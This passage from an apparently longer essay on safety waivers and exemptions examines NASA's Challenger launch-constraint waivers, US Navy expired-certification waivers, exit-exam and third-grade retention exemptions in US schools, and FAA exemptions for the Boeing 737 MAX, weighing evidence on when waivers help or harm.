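L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next Shuttle launch. Two NASA officials told the Commission that the agency had approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead, but Weeks denied this. He said that people in the programme considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts fit badly.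 That assumption was not in the waiver. Years later, some Thiokol and Marshall documents still listed the joint as 1R.

Meanwhile the rings were coming back damaged. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch them, but it had eroded one by 0.053 inches on the second flight, in 1981. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA accepted the difference, about 5%, as a margin of safety and kept flying. Then, in June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight that April. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Only the second ring, which was also damaged, had held the gas in.

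Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July with a *launch constraint*. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for every flight, six in a row, and five of them returned with new signs of heat or gas at the seals. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest observations at each readiness review and showing that they were still within past experience, so by his account it did not require a repair before launch.

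The waivers came with a compensating measure that may have made things worse. Mulloy's team thought the leak test on the April flight had used too little pressure to reveal a bad ring, so they relied on a stronger test, at 200 pounds per square inch. But the test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and gas jets through such holes eroded the rings. Nozzle rings showed damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, on 56% after NASA raised it to 100, and on 88% after it reached 200. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol admitted they had known the test could contribute to the damage.

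NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle programme manager. According to the Commission, neither he nor the headquarters official above him knew about the constraint or any of the six waivers, so the waivers carried no political penalty of the sort Lohmann describes. There was no record of a waiver for the next flight, Challenger's. In December, Thiokol had proposed that NASA close the problem in its tracking system, even though work on a repair was continuing. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 Marshall's records listed the problem as closed.

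Challenger launched five days later, with its booster joints at about 31°F. The night before, Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, but the company's managers overruled them. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

Enforcing the launch constraint that NASA waived might not have saved Challenger. Mulloy had imposed the constraint because of a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments, a type covered by the 1983 waiver. Enforcing the constraint would have grounded the Shuttle for a time, but NASA might have repaired only the nozzle joint and then launched. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failure of his analysis for one type of joint hadn't made him doubt it for the other.

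The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because managers treated each safe return as evidence that they could lower their standards a little. A few successes are very weak evidence about a risk of this kind. Even if every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, six in a row would return safely 53% of the time. The damage was much better evidence than the safe landings, but when managers considered temperature, they looked only at the flights with damage and saw no pattern. If they had included the flights without damage, they would have found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

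### Misconduct or normalisation of deviance?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a possible case of misconduct. Misconduct, as she defined it, had to involve breaking rules, so she looked closely at the violations that the Commission had reported, she explains in a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that many of them weren't violations, because NASA's procedures allowed managers to waive requirements and launch constraints, and the managers had used those procedures.

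Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers find something that the design didn't predict, study it and decide that it is acceptable. They then compare the next surprise with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design. NASA first expected no erosion, then relied on a calculated limit of 0.090 inches, and then asked at a readiness review whether new damage was within past experience. Each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Schedule pressure shaped what they thought was reasonable, without anyone deciding to risk lives.

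The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and that they failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. There is good evidence for this, including signs that not everyone had come to accept the deviance as normal. Ray had objected since 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing that a seal failure could kill a crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!"

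On the other hand, Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying "under normal circumstances", meaning conditions within the range of their existing data. He objected to Challenger's launch because the cold was outside that range. So even one of the strongest critics had partly accepted the new baseline. The Commission also found that, in the reviews for Challenger's flight, Marshall's managers seemed to believe they had an ample margin. This fits Vaughan's account better than the view that managers knew the danger and hid it.

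The failure to report the waivers is harder to explain as an honest change in beliefs. A manager who sincerely thinks a risk is acceptable still has a duty to tell his superiors that he has waived a constraint six times. The Commission's chapter on NASA's safety programme cites failures that the Shuttle programme manager identified, including missing requirements for reporting problems, poor analysis of trends and misrepresentation of how critical the seals were.

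The disagreement matters for waiver design. If grantors knowingly take unacceptable risks, penalties and outside scrutiny should help. If they sincerely believe the risk is acceptable, penalties will do less, and somebody needs to compare each new case with the original standard instead of the previous waiver. The evidence from NASA gives reason to use both penalties with outside scrutiny and comparison with the original standard.

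### Expired certifications in the US Navy

In the summer of 2017, the US Navy destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Both destroyers were based in Japan and had crews with expired training certifications. The Navy had a waiver programme called Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plans. Defense News' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* reported that local commanders, fleet trainers and commanders in the United States could use it to keep a ship on patrol after its qualifications had lapsed, even in navigation or damage control. Several retired senior officials had never heard of the programme.

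We have better data on the Navy than on NASA. In January 2015, 7% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired, according to *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By June 2017, 37% had expired. More than two thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier, so most weren't short gaps between tests.

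Other counts differ somewhat. Federal News Network (2018) reports a rise from 6% to 40%, with 15 of 22 certifications expired on the Fitzgerald and seven on the McCain. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-733*, a senator cited press reports that the Fitzgerald's certifications had expired in all ten main mission areas and the McCain's in six. These figures all show that lapses were common, though they count different things.

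The crews had little chance to do the required work. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26% of their time training and 19% deployed. Those based in Japan were scheduled to spend 0% training and 67% deployed. Sailors called this "train on the margins", meaning they trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages. In terms of the applicant model, meeting the standard meant giving up a ship's time on patrol. The commanders who approved the waivers also needed the ships at sea, partly to defend against North Korean missiles.

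Pendleton also reported that in 2015 the Defense Department agreed to GAO's recommendation of a sustainable schedule and said it had drawn one up. Two years later, the cruisers and destroyers in Japan still weren't using it. The waivers may have contributed to that delay, since they let ships sail without a workable schedule. If so, this was a soft budget constraint with training time in place of money. But Pendleton attributed the lack of training to heavy demand for ships, which might have been enough on its own.

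Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, told Congress that the programme began as a way to reduce risk, with substitute measures and a new date for the missed training, but "devolved into almost a rubber stamp", according to Federal News Network. He called this normalisation of deviance. The U.S. Navy's review of the accidents similarly found that pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to rationalise declining standards.

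The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* objected to this sort of language in a separate Navy review, because saying that standards drift and cultures decay obscures who made the mistakes and lets senior leaders escape blame for their part. The objection has some force here, since particular officers approved the waivers and particular officials left the training schedule as it was. But so many people were involved that replacing one or two of them probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

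The expired certifications don't prove that waivers caused the collisions. Three of the Navy's four serious accidents at sea in 2017 involved ships based in Japan, which was home to only 21 of its 277 ships, but those ships also spent much more time deployed, and in busy waters. A lapsed certification also doesn't always mean an incompetent crew. The Navy was short of trainers, with teams that were supposed to have 180 people missing 30 to 40, according to Federal News Network. Both this case and Challenger are well documented because they ended in deaths. Waiver programmes that run for years without an accident are rarely investigated, so these two cases can't show how often such programmes go wrong.

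The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017, as its review also recommended, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*. Commanders then assessed the 18 ships based in Japan against the Navy's own test of basic readiness. They found 15 ready for sea and kept three in port for training and maintenance, according to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019). These assessments came after the accidents, so they can't show what condition the crews had been in before. Commanders can still operate outside the rules, but they must now notify a four-star admiral.

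## Waivers and alternative pathways in school testing

Most evidence on the NASA and Navy waivers comes from disaster investigations. School testing provides many more cases, because some states record how students met or bypassed a test requirement and what happened to them afterward.

American schools commonly use two gates of this kind. Students must pass an *exit exam* to receive a high school diploma. A promotion test, often in reading at the end of third grade (around age nine), determines whether a child moves up a grade or repeats the year. In 1982 North Carolina became the first state to withhold diplomas from students who failed a mandatory state test, and 26 states had adopted exit exams by 2008, as McNeil (2008) reported in *Exit Scramble*.

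A student who fails an exit exam can usually take it again. Many states also accept a score from another test, such as the SAT college entrance exam, or a project or portfolio of schoolwork. Some grant waivers or hear appeals, and some give a lesser credential, such as a certificate of attendance, to students who fail. In 2008, 18 of the 23 states that had fully phased in their exams offered students without disabilities an alternative.

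States often added these routes once they saw how many students would fail. When New Jersey introduced a harder version of its back-up exam in 2010, nearly 2,000 seniors failed, and the state let them appeal rather than tell them at the last minute that they wouldn't graduate. Arizona temporarily let students with good enough grades graduate without passing its exam, and in 2008, the year the rule was due to expire, the legislature extended it indefinitely. Much like Dewatripont and Maskin's lender with a half-finished project, a state that announces years ahead that it will refuse diplomas eventually has to refuse them to thousands of seniors or back down.

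### How many students go around the test

In 2008 the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, asked states with exit exams what percentage of students had failed the exam and graduated anyway, and fewer than half of the states could answer.

Camden, a poor city in New Jersey, had one of the highest recorded rates of graduation on appeal. In 2014, 48% of its seniors failed both the exit exam and an easier, untimed alternative, then graduated by appealing to the state, according to WAMC's *Almost Half Of Camden, N.J. Students Graduate On Appeal*. Across New Jersey, 1,400 seniors graduated on appeal.

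An appeal consisted of samples of classwork, such as a marked algebra problem or an essay with a teacher's comments. Francheska Lassalle, who had spent most of her life in Puerto Rico and struggled with English, had failed the two exams four times in all. For her appeal, she wrote six pages about her home town, then revised them because the first version was too weak. She could redo each maths problem until she got a good grade. A guidance counsellor said no student at the school had lost an appeal in the past few years. Schools may have submitted only work that met the standard, so this doesn't prove that the state approved weak appeals. But with unlimited attempts and a teacher's help, most students who kept trying would probably succeed.

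Indiana makes waivers harder to get. Students there must show they are ready for college or work, for instance with an SAT score or a C average in at least two advanced vocational courses. A senior who wants a waiver must normally have tried at least three of the options, kept a C average overall and attended school 95% of the time. The share of students using waivers fell from 7% in the Class of 2022 to 4.5% in the Class of 2023, according to Chalkbeat's *Waivers from Indiana graduation requirements are declining*.

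A law discouraging waivers took effect with the next class. Students can still graduate with waivers, but the law penalizes the schools that grant them by limiting how many of those graduates count in the published graduation rate. The limit was 9% of the graduating class in 2024 and 6% in 2025, and it is 3% for 2026. At Ben Davis High School, where 36% of graduates in one class had waivers, most of those students would not have counted.

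In 2024, 90.23% of Indiana's students graduated, and 87.53% did so without a waiver. In 2025 the figures were 91.83% and 90.34%, according to WJTS's *Indiana Sees Third Straight Year of Graduation Rate Gains* (2026), so the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 1.5. The limit may keep some waiver graduates out of the overall rate, so the gap may understate how many waivers schools granted. The rate without waivers doesn't have this problem. It was 84.92% in 2023, according to WISH-TV's *Indiana’s high school graduation rate hit record high in 2024*, so it rose by more than five points in two years.

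The law doesn't explain all of the decline in waivers, which began before it took effect. Schools may have been preparing for it, but the Class of 2023 was also the first that had to use the state's new set of options in place of the old exam. Another reason, according to Lauren Franklin, a principal in Indianapolis, was that getting a student to qualify for a waiver took so much work that her staff might as well work a little harder and do without one. The applicant model in the previous section predicts this when applying for a waiver takes nearly as much work as meeting the requirement.

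At George Washington High School, also in Indianapolis, staff track every senior on a colour-coded whiteboard and meet weekly to discuss them. The share of students who graduated without a waiver rose from about 73% in 2022 to 89% in 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *IPS surpasses state graduation rates for Black, Hispanic students* (2026). These rates don't show whether students learned more or staff became better at finding each student an option they could pass.

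Washington State replaced its exit exam with a choice of several pathways. Around one in five seniors in the Class of 2023 had no pathway and so weren't on track to graduate on time. About the same share had failed to graduate on time in 2019, the exam's last year, according to Chalkbeat's *Many states picked diploma pathways over high school exit exams*. The two figures measure slightly different things, and some students in the Class of 2023 relied on pandemic waivers that no longer exist. Still, there is little sign in these figures that adding pathways solved the problem of students not graduating on time statewide.

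Some districts did better, such as Toppenish, which offers many vocational courses. Its graduation rate rose from 81% to 89% overall and from 67% to 88% among Native students. Elsewhere, some students with no plans to enlist ended up in the military pathway because its aptitude test is easier to pass. When a state accepts any of several tests, the easiest one in effect becomes the standard, at least for students whose advisers know which test is easiest.

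### Maryland's Bridge Plan

Maryland adopted its Bridge Plan in 2007, after as few as one in five students passed the exit exams at some low-income high schools. Jerry Weast, who ran Montgomery County's schools, called it an "escape hatch" that created a "mirage of accountability". Lincove, Mata and Cortes tested this claim in *A Bridge to Graduation* (2022) by following students for a year after high school.

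Students in the study had to pass exams in algebra, biology and English. Anyone who failed an exam twice could do a Bridge project in that subject instead. Teachers used the failed exams to identify which skills the student had not yet demonstrated, then helped design a project to demonstrate them. A district panel judged the project. Students could keep retaking the exam while they worked on it. Everyone who succeeded by either route received the same diploma.

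The study covered 139,757 seniors due to graduate between 2012 and 2015. About 74% passed every exam within two attempts, another 15% passed on later retakes, 8.4% graduated with at least one Bridge project, and 3% didn't graduate on time. About a third of the students eligible for Bridge used it.

Only 37% of Bridge graduates went to college within a year, compared with 54% of those who passed on a retake. But the Bridge graduates also had lower exam scores and were more likely to be poor or in special education, so the researchers compared students at the same school who had the same sex, race and eligibility for subsidised lunches, and whose second failing scores were in the same range (up to 25 points short of passing, 26 to 50, or more than 50). They also adjusted for test scores, absences and suspensions in eighth grade, before anyone had taken an exit exam.

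| Outcome for Bridge graduates in the first year | Compared with similar students who passed on a retake | Compared with similar students who didn't graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in college | About 6 points lower | 6 to 9 points higher |
| Employed, if not in college | No clear difference | 7 to 9 points higher |
| Earnings if not in college, algebra | 11.7% lower | No clear difference |
| Earnings if not in college, biology | No clear difference | 26% higher |
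| Earnings if not in college, English | No clear difference | 19% higher |

The algebra gap in earnings was about $210 per quarter. It could reflect shorter hours as well as lower hourly pay, since the data contain only total earnings. A second method of matching students gave similar results, with a somewhat larger gap in college attendance and a smaller algebra gap in earnings.

The similar employment rates are weaker evidence than they seem that the project certifies the same thing as the exam. An employer can't tell from the diploma which route an applicant took. The two groups would find jobs at similar rates if they were equally skilled, but the same could happen if they weren't and employers hadn't yet noticed. One year is a short time to notice, especially in the kinds of jobs that most 18-year-olds do.

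The gaps that did appear are also hard to interpret, because students got into the comparison group by passing the exam. Two students may have had the same score on their second attempt, but one later passed and the other may have tried again and failed. Some of the difference in college attendance and earnings could therefore come from differences between the students that existed before anyone began a project. Lincove and her colleagues acknowledge that no available method fully removes this problem. They also suspect that the college gap comes mostly from students' own choices, because most two-year colleges admit anyone.

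The comparison with students who didn't graduate is a strong reason to offer the route, but it is weak evidence of the projects' standard. Of the two groups, only the Bridge graduates had a diploma, which can help someone get a job regardless of what they had to do to earn it.

On balance, the projects look like a tolerable substitute for the exam in biology and English and probably a weaker one in algebra. This is an average over 24 school districts. Each district had its own panel, so a project that passed in one might have failed in another, although the state described Bridge as "no easier" than the exam.

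The Fordham Institute, a think tank that favours strict standards, concluded after reading the study that programmes like Bridge may be needed as a last resort. It reasoned that a non-standard diploma is clearly better for at-risk students than dropping out.

### Alternatives and dropping out

Students who expect to fail an exit exam may leave school before they have to take it, and an alternative route to a diploma might persuade them to stay. Poquette and Butler (2018), two researchers in Kentucky's education department, reviewed the evidence in *Understanding the Policy Context of High School Exit Exams* while the state was considering an exit exam. Only one of the 11 studies that met their criteria compared states with and without alternatives, and they called the evidence on this question "very limited".

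Steven Hemelt and Dave Marcotte studied data from 11,000 school districts between 1998 and 2008. Exit exams were associated with a 23% higher dropout rate in states with no alternative route to a diploma, but the researchers found no overall effect in states that offered one. Among Black students in states without an alternative, the twelfth-grade dropout rate rose by more than 50% for boys and 65% for girls. Where alternatives existed, the rise for Black boys was less than half as large. Hispanic students, however, dropped out more in both groups of states.

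The type of alternative also seemed to matter. Accepting scores from other tests was associated with more students dropping out in tenth and eleventh grade, but allowing portfolios or waivers was not. Perhaps students who had failed one test expected to fail another.

Hemelt and Marcotte couldn't separate the effect of the alternatives from other changes states made at the same time. Their results fit the view that alternatives keep students in school, but those results come from one correlational study.

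Poquette and Butler also found little evidence that exit exams improved achievement, college attendance or employment. One partial exception was Texas, where students who narrowly failed in English, maths or science later took more courses in that subject. If the exams do little for students, those who are exempted don't miss much.

### Who gets the exemptions

Since 2002, Florida has required third-graders to reach the second-lowest of five levels on its reading test before they enter fourth grade. *The Uneven Implementation of Universal School Policies* (LiCalsi and Figlio, 2014) lists the exemptions. Schools can promote children who have recently started learning English, have certain disabilities, or have already repeated two years. They can also promote a child who does well enough on another reading test, or whose teacher assembles a portfolio showing the child can read.

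These exemptions covered only about half of the children who were promoted despite failing the test. An earlier study by Greene and Winters found that 44% of the children who failed in the first year were in fourth grade the following year. Exemptions for language, disability, other test scores or repeated years accounted for 22 of those 44 percentage points, and portfolios for another 3. For 17 points, the school had recorded an ordinary promotion on academic grounds, which the children's scores should have ruled out. The remaining 2 points had no reason on file. Some of these entries may have been clerical errors, and the rest were open breaches of the rule. A state that counted only its exemptions would have missed more than 40% of these promotions.

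In the published version of the Florida paper, LiCalsi, Ozek and Figlio (2019) compared children who scored just above and just below the cutoff. Children a point or two apart read about equally well, so a sudden jump in retention (making a child repeat the year) at the cutoff shows the effect of the rule. After the researchers controlled for whether each child was eligible for an exemption, that jump was 14% larger for children whose mothers hadn't finished high school than for children whose mothers had at least a bachelor's degree. The 14% is a relative difference, so if failing raised the chance of repeating the year by 30 percentage points for children of the more educated mothers, it would raise it by about 34 points for children of the less educated mothers.

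The gap came mainly from subjective exemptions such as portfolios. An exemption based on another test depends on the score, but a portfolio exemption requires someone to decide to assemble the portfolio and someone to find it convincing. Parents can influence both decisions by asking. LiCalsi and Figlio cite research in which middle-class parents treated dealings with schools as a continuing negotiation, while working-class parents rarely asked for changes even when they thought their child would benefit. More educated mothers may also have been more anxious to avoid retention, since fewer than 1% of their children repeated third grade before the rule, compared with more than 6% of children whose mothers hadn't finished high school.

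LiCalsi told Bridge Michigan (*Will Michigan 3rd-grade reading law hurt poor?*) that before the rule, children with similar scores had similar chances of repeating the year, whatever their background. If so, a strict rule with flexible exemptions treated families less equally than teachers' own judgement had.

New York City's schools held back only about 13% of the students who failed the state's tests. *Retention Heterogeneity in New York City Schools* (Almond, Lee and Schwartz, 2016) found that failing was 120% more likely to lead to retention for Black students than for white students, and 60% more likely for Hispanic students. Failing was also 25% more likely to lead to retention for girls than for boys. In Michigan, *Following the Letter of the Law* (Utter, Westall and Strunk, 2023) found that districts disproportionately held back poor children.

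It remains in dispute whether repeating a year helps children, so it is also unclear whether those who got exemptions were better off. A recent Texas study found that repeating a year did long-run harm but didn't measure whether the threat of retention made teachers, parents and students work harder, according to Chalkbeat's *Holding kids back in 3rd grade can raise test scores* (2026).

Research in Michigan suggests that a gate can help even when it stops almost nobody. Being flagged for retention because of a low score raised a child's chance of repeating the year by only 3.4 percentage points. Yet flagged children's reading improved modestly, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, according to *Assessing the impact of grade retention*. The gains were similar in districts that held nobody back. Surveys suggested that flagged children got more help with reading whether or not they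 repeated the year, which is probably why they improved. In such a system, schools can waive retention and lose little if they keep the extra help.

### The argument that one test misjudges some students

Defenders of waivers and alternative pathways often point out that test scores contain errors. *Graduation Test Update* (2023), by FairTest, a group that campaigns against exit exams, argues that some students who know the subject still fail, and that retakes only partly solve this. Chester Finn, then president of the Fordham Institute and a supporter of exams, accepted in 2008 that nobody's life should be ruined by doing badly on one kind of test, but he thought that too many alternatives would make having an exam less meaningful.

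Florida's figures are direct evidence of such misjudgements. In the rule's first year, 7% of the children who failed the state test were promoted because they passed another reading test. They usually had to score higher than half of the children on whom that test was standardised, a much higher level than the state required on its own test, so it's unlikely that all of them passed by luck. The true share of misjudged children was probably higher, since a child could read well enough for fourth grade and still fall short of that level.

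But misjudgement of this kind explains only part of the 44% who moved up. Some of the other exemptions exist because repeating third grade may not be the right remedy, even for a child who has just started learning English and can't yet read it.

Errors in the test are an even less convincing explanation for Camden, where nearly half the seniors failed two exams, one of them untimed. Random errors would not make so many capable students fail both. Language difficulties may explain some of the failures, and Lassalle might have done better on a maths test in Spanish. Camden's superintendent, Paymon Rouhanifard, didn't blame errors in the test. He agreed that the district's standards had been too low for too long, but thought it unacceptable to hold back half the senior class because they couldn't pass a test, when young people in the city already had few opportunities.

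One argument for waivers is that the test misjudges some students, and another is that refusing diplomas does too much harm even if every score is accurate. The two arguments call for different waivers. If the test misjudges students, the appeal should require better evidence of what they know. If refusal is too harmful, better evidence won't help, and the state should probably lower the standard openly or offer another credential. New Jersey used an appeal about students' knowledge to address a problem that was at least partly about the consequences of failure, which may be why a single algebra problem could count as evidence.

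### Where the states stand

Most states have now dropped the high school graduation exam, and by May 2025 only six required one, after New York and Massachusetts ended theirs during that school year. If the other states on FairTest's list for the Class of 2024 have kept theirs, the six are Florida, Louisiana, New Jersey, Ohio, Texas and Virginia. Several states, including California, Georgia and Texas, had earlier given diplomas retroactively to students who had failed the exam.

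Nearly half the states offer more than one type of diploma or pathway to one, and the country has more than 100 ways to graduate. In the 2024–25 school year, Washington added a pathway that lets students graduate with a project, work experience or community service. Students can do this under an outside mentor, but the state has no clear rules for vetting mentors. In 2025, its board of education was preparing to overhaul the graduation requirements again. Indiana will introduce new diploma requirements for the Class of 2029, according to WBAA's *Indiana’s 2025 graduation rate hits record high but racial, economic gaps remain* (2026).

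The alternatives may have hastened the end of the exams by making them seem pointless, as Finn feared, or they may have delayed it by helping the students whose failure would have caused the most anger. Maryland's history fits the second explanation better, because its board adopted the Bridge Plan while some members were trying to drop the exam requirement.

### Diplomas and dangerous products

Giving a diploma to someone who can't do algebra harms few other people. An employer may have to train or replace a new worker, and other graduates' diplomas may lose a little value. Much of the harm falls on the graduate, who may, for instance, start a college course without the necessary maths. Refusing a diploma to a capable student can do that student much more harm.

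The earlier formula for when waivers do more good than harm shows how much this matters. Suppose that wrongly granting a diploma does half as much harm as rightly granting one does good, and that two unqualified students apply for every qualified one. Waivers then do more good than harm as long as the grantor approves qualified students at a higher rate than unqualified ones. In the earlier example, which had the same mix of applicants but a harm 100 times the benefit, the rate had to be more than 200 times as high. A panel as lenient as the one that heard Camden's appeals could therefore be defensible for diplomas but disastrous for aircraft or AI models.

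## Exemptions and equivalence findings in product certification

Aviation regulators also approve products that miss a requirement, even though a false pass can kill hundreds of people. Their procedures require far more evidence than Camden's appeals did, but they differ considerably from one another in what the applicant has to prove.

### Three ways to certify an aircraft that misses a rule

In the United States, a new airliner design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer submits its drawings, test reports and calculations, and the FAA checks them against its airworthiness rules. Suppose one rule says that the crew must be able to open an emergency door by hand within ten seconds. (The rule and its numbers are invented.)

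A manufacturer might fit a powered door that has a backup battery and opens in three seconds but can't be opened by hand. Under the certification rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the FAA can accept the design if its other features "provide an equivalent level of safety". This is an alternative pathway because the design achieves the rule's aim by other means. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires the applicant to certify that its data show compliance or that other factors compensate for any standard it missed, and the applicant also needs the FAA's agreement.

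Another manufacturer might have a door that takes fifteen seconds and a better hinge that is two years away. It can't claim equivalence, so it needs an exemption. eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures* requires its petition to explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and either why it "would not adversely affect safety" or how it would be at least as safe as the rule. The FAA normally publishes a summary, allows about 20 days for comments and puts its written decision in a public docket. It can skip the comment period for good cause, and one factor it considers is whether delay would hurt the applicant.

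An applicant must still make a safety case even when an exemption would benefit the public. But "would not adversely affect safety" leaves room for argument about what to compare the design with. The fifteen-second door is less safe than a door that meets the rule, but no less safe than the fifteen-second doors already flying.

A third manufacturer might be updating an old model that was certified when the rule allowed fifteen seconds. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use an earlier version of a rule if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, that it doesn't affect the door, or that meeting the new rule would be impractical or would not "contribute materially" to safety. The manufacturer still has to persuade the FAA, but it doesn't have to show that the old door is as safe as one that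 meets the new rule.

This third route has limits. An application to change an airliner lasts five years, after which the manufacturer must meet the rules in force on a later date it chooses. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with all previous relevant changes. The FAA can also impose *special conditions*, extra requirements for a new or unusual feature that the existing rules don't cover adequately.

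### The 737 MAX as an old aircraft

In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a change to the certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered its handling in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two MAX 8s crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

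The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign regulators, to review the certification. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the process for changed models had not dealt adequately with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. According to FlightGlobal, the panel also urged the FAA to examine whether aircraft like the MAX should need entirely new certificates.

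The rule for changed models encourages engineers to review an aircraft part by part, testing only what has changed against current standards. But pilots have to handle the new and old parts together. On the 737 MAX, a sensor fault could set off new software and several warnings at once, in a cockpit whose older alerting system didn't rank them by urgency. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had used the changed-model rule to get relief from newer requirements for crew alerts.

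A new certificate might not have prevented the 737 Max crashes. MCAS was a change to the aircraft, so amending the existing certificate did not generally allow Boeing to ignore current safety standards for it. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, international regulators' findings suggested that Boeing had in effect audited its own design while the FAA was unable to do its oversight job. The same reviewers could have made the same mistake when assessing MCAS for a new certificate.

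### Congress changes a deadline

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that required a modern alerting system in every airliner certified after 27 December 2022. The system had to distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories, and help the crew decide what to do first. Boeing was still awaiting approval for the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, and neither looked likely to make the deadline.

In 2022 Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, threatened to cancel the MAX 10 if Congress didn't change the law, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*. Congress amended the law that December, in effect exempting a class of aircraft. Under the U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting*, the ban now doesn't apply to any application submitted before 27 December 2020.

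Boeing argued on safety grounds that pilots often move between versions of the same aircraft, and that two different alerting systems in one family could confuse them. That argument deserves some weight, but it would apply to almost any improvement in an old family of aircraft. Boeing also didn't have to defend it in a petition to the FAA. The exemption depends on a filing date, which has no bearing on whether an aircraft's alerts are good enough.

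As a compensating measure, Congress required Boeing to give the MAX a better way of measuring the angle at which its wings meet the air, the reading that had misled MCAS, and to give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings. New MAXs must have both features starting one year after the MAX 10's certification, and those already in service must have them within three years of it. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, notes that the approval triggers new requirements across the MAX fleet.

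The exemption may therefore have made more aircraft safer than the original deadline would have, because the deadline applied only to new certificates, not to the MAX 8s and 9s already in service. However, Congress could have ordered the improvements to those aircraft without exempting the new ones, so this supports the compensating measure more than the exemption.

### The anti-ice petition

In 2023 Boeing asked for a more ordinary exemption, for the MAX 7. The MAX has a system that heats the front of its engine housings to keep ice off. Boeing had discovered that running it in dry air could overheat the carbon composite there and weaken it within about five minutes. Pieces could then break off and pierce the cabin or damage the wing or tail. The cockpit had no alert to remind pilots to turn the system off. Since August the FAA had required crews of the MAX 8 and MAX 9 to remember to do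 so.

FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) lists the rules from which Boeing wanted relief until 31 May 2026 while it developed a fix. In April 2023, an FAA notice had already announced Boeing's petition for relief for the same model until March 2027, so that the company could redesign electronics that control the wing flaps and slats.

Boeing argued that the engine damage was "extremely improbable" and would require several independent failures. It added that the MAX had flown over 6.5 million hours without losing any parts in this way. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. FAA guidance treats "extremely improbable" as roughly one event in a billion flight hours. If no events occur in $n$ hours, the data rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about

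$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{6{,}500{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}200{,}000}.$$

A hazard occurring at more than 400 times the acceptable rate could easily have produced the same clean record. Boeing's case therefore depended on its claim that several things had to go wrong independently. Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, two retired FAA engineers advising a group opposed to the exemption, said they saw only one thing that had to go wrong, which was a pilot forgetting to turn off the heat.

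Boeing also argued that the MAX 7, under the same restriction, would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, accepted the restriction for those aircraft because the alternative was to ground the fleet, but he recommended rejecting the petition for the MAX 7. Delaying a new model does much less damage than grounding hundreds of aircraft that airlines already depend on, so a regulator can more easily insist on a repair before release. If it grants the exemption, it will later have to choose between accepting the restriction and grounding aircraft in service.

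The public procedure gave opponents time to organise. The pilots' union at American Airlines objected, and Boeing came under much closer scrutiny after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in early January 2024. Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, wrote to the FAA on 24 January that she strongly opposed the petition. Boeing withdrew it five days later. CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7* reports that the company said it was still confident in the proposal but would fix the system during certification instead. We don't know how strict the FAA would have been, because it never ruled on the petition. But the case shows that an applicant may give up a request it has to defend in public, as NASA's managers never had to do with the Shuttle's launch-constraint waivers.

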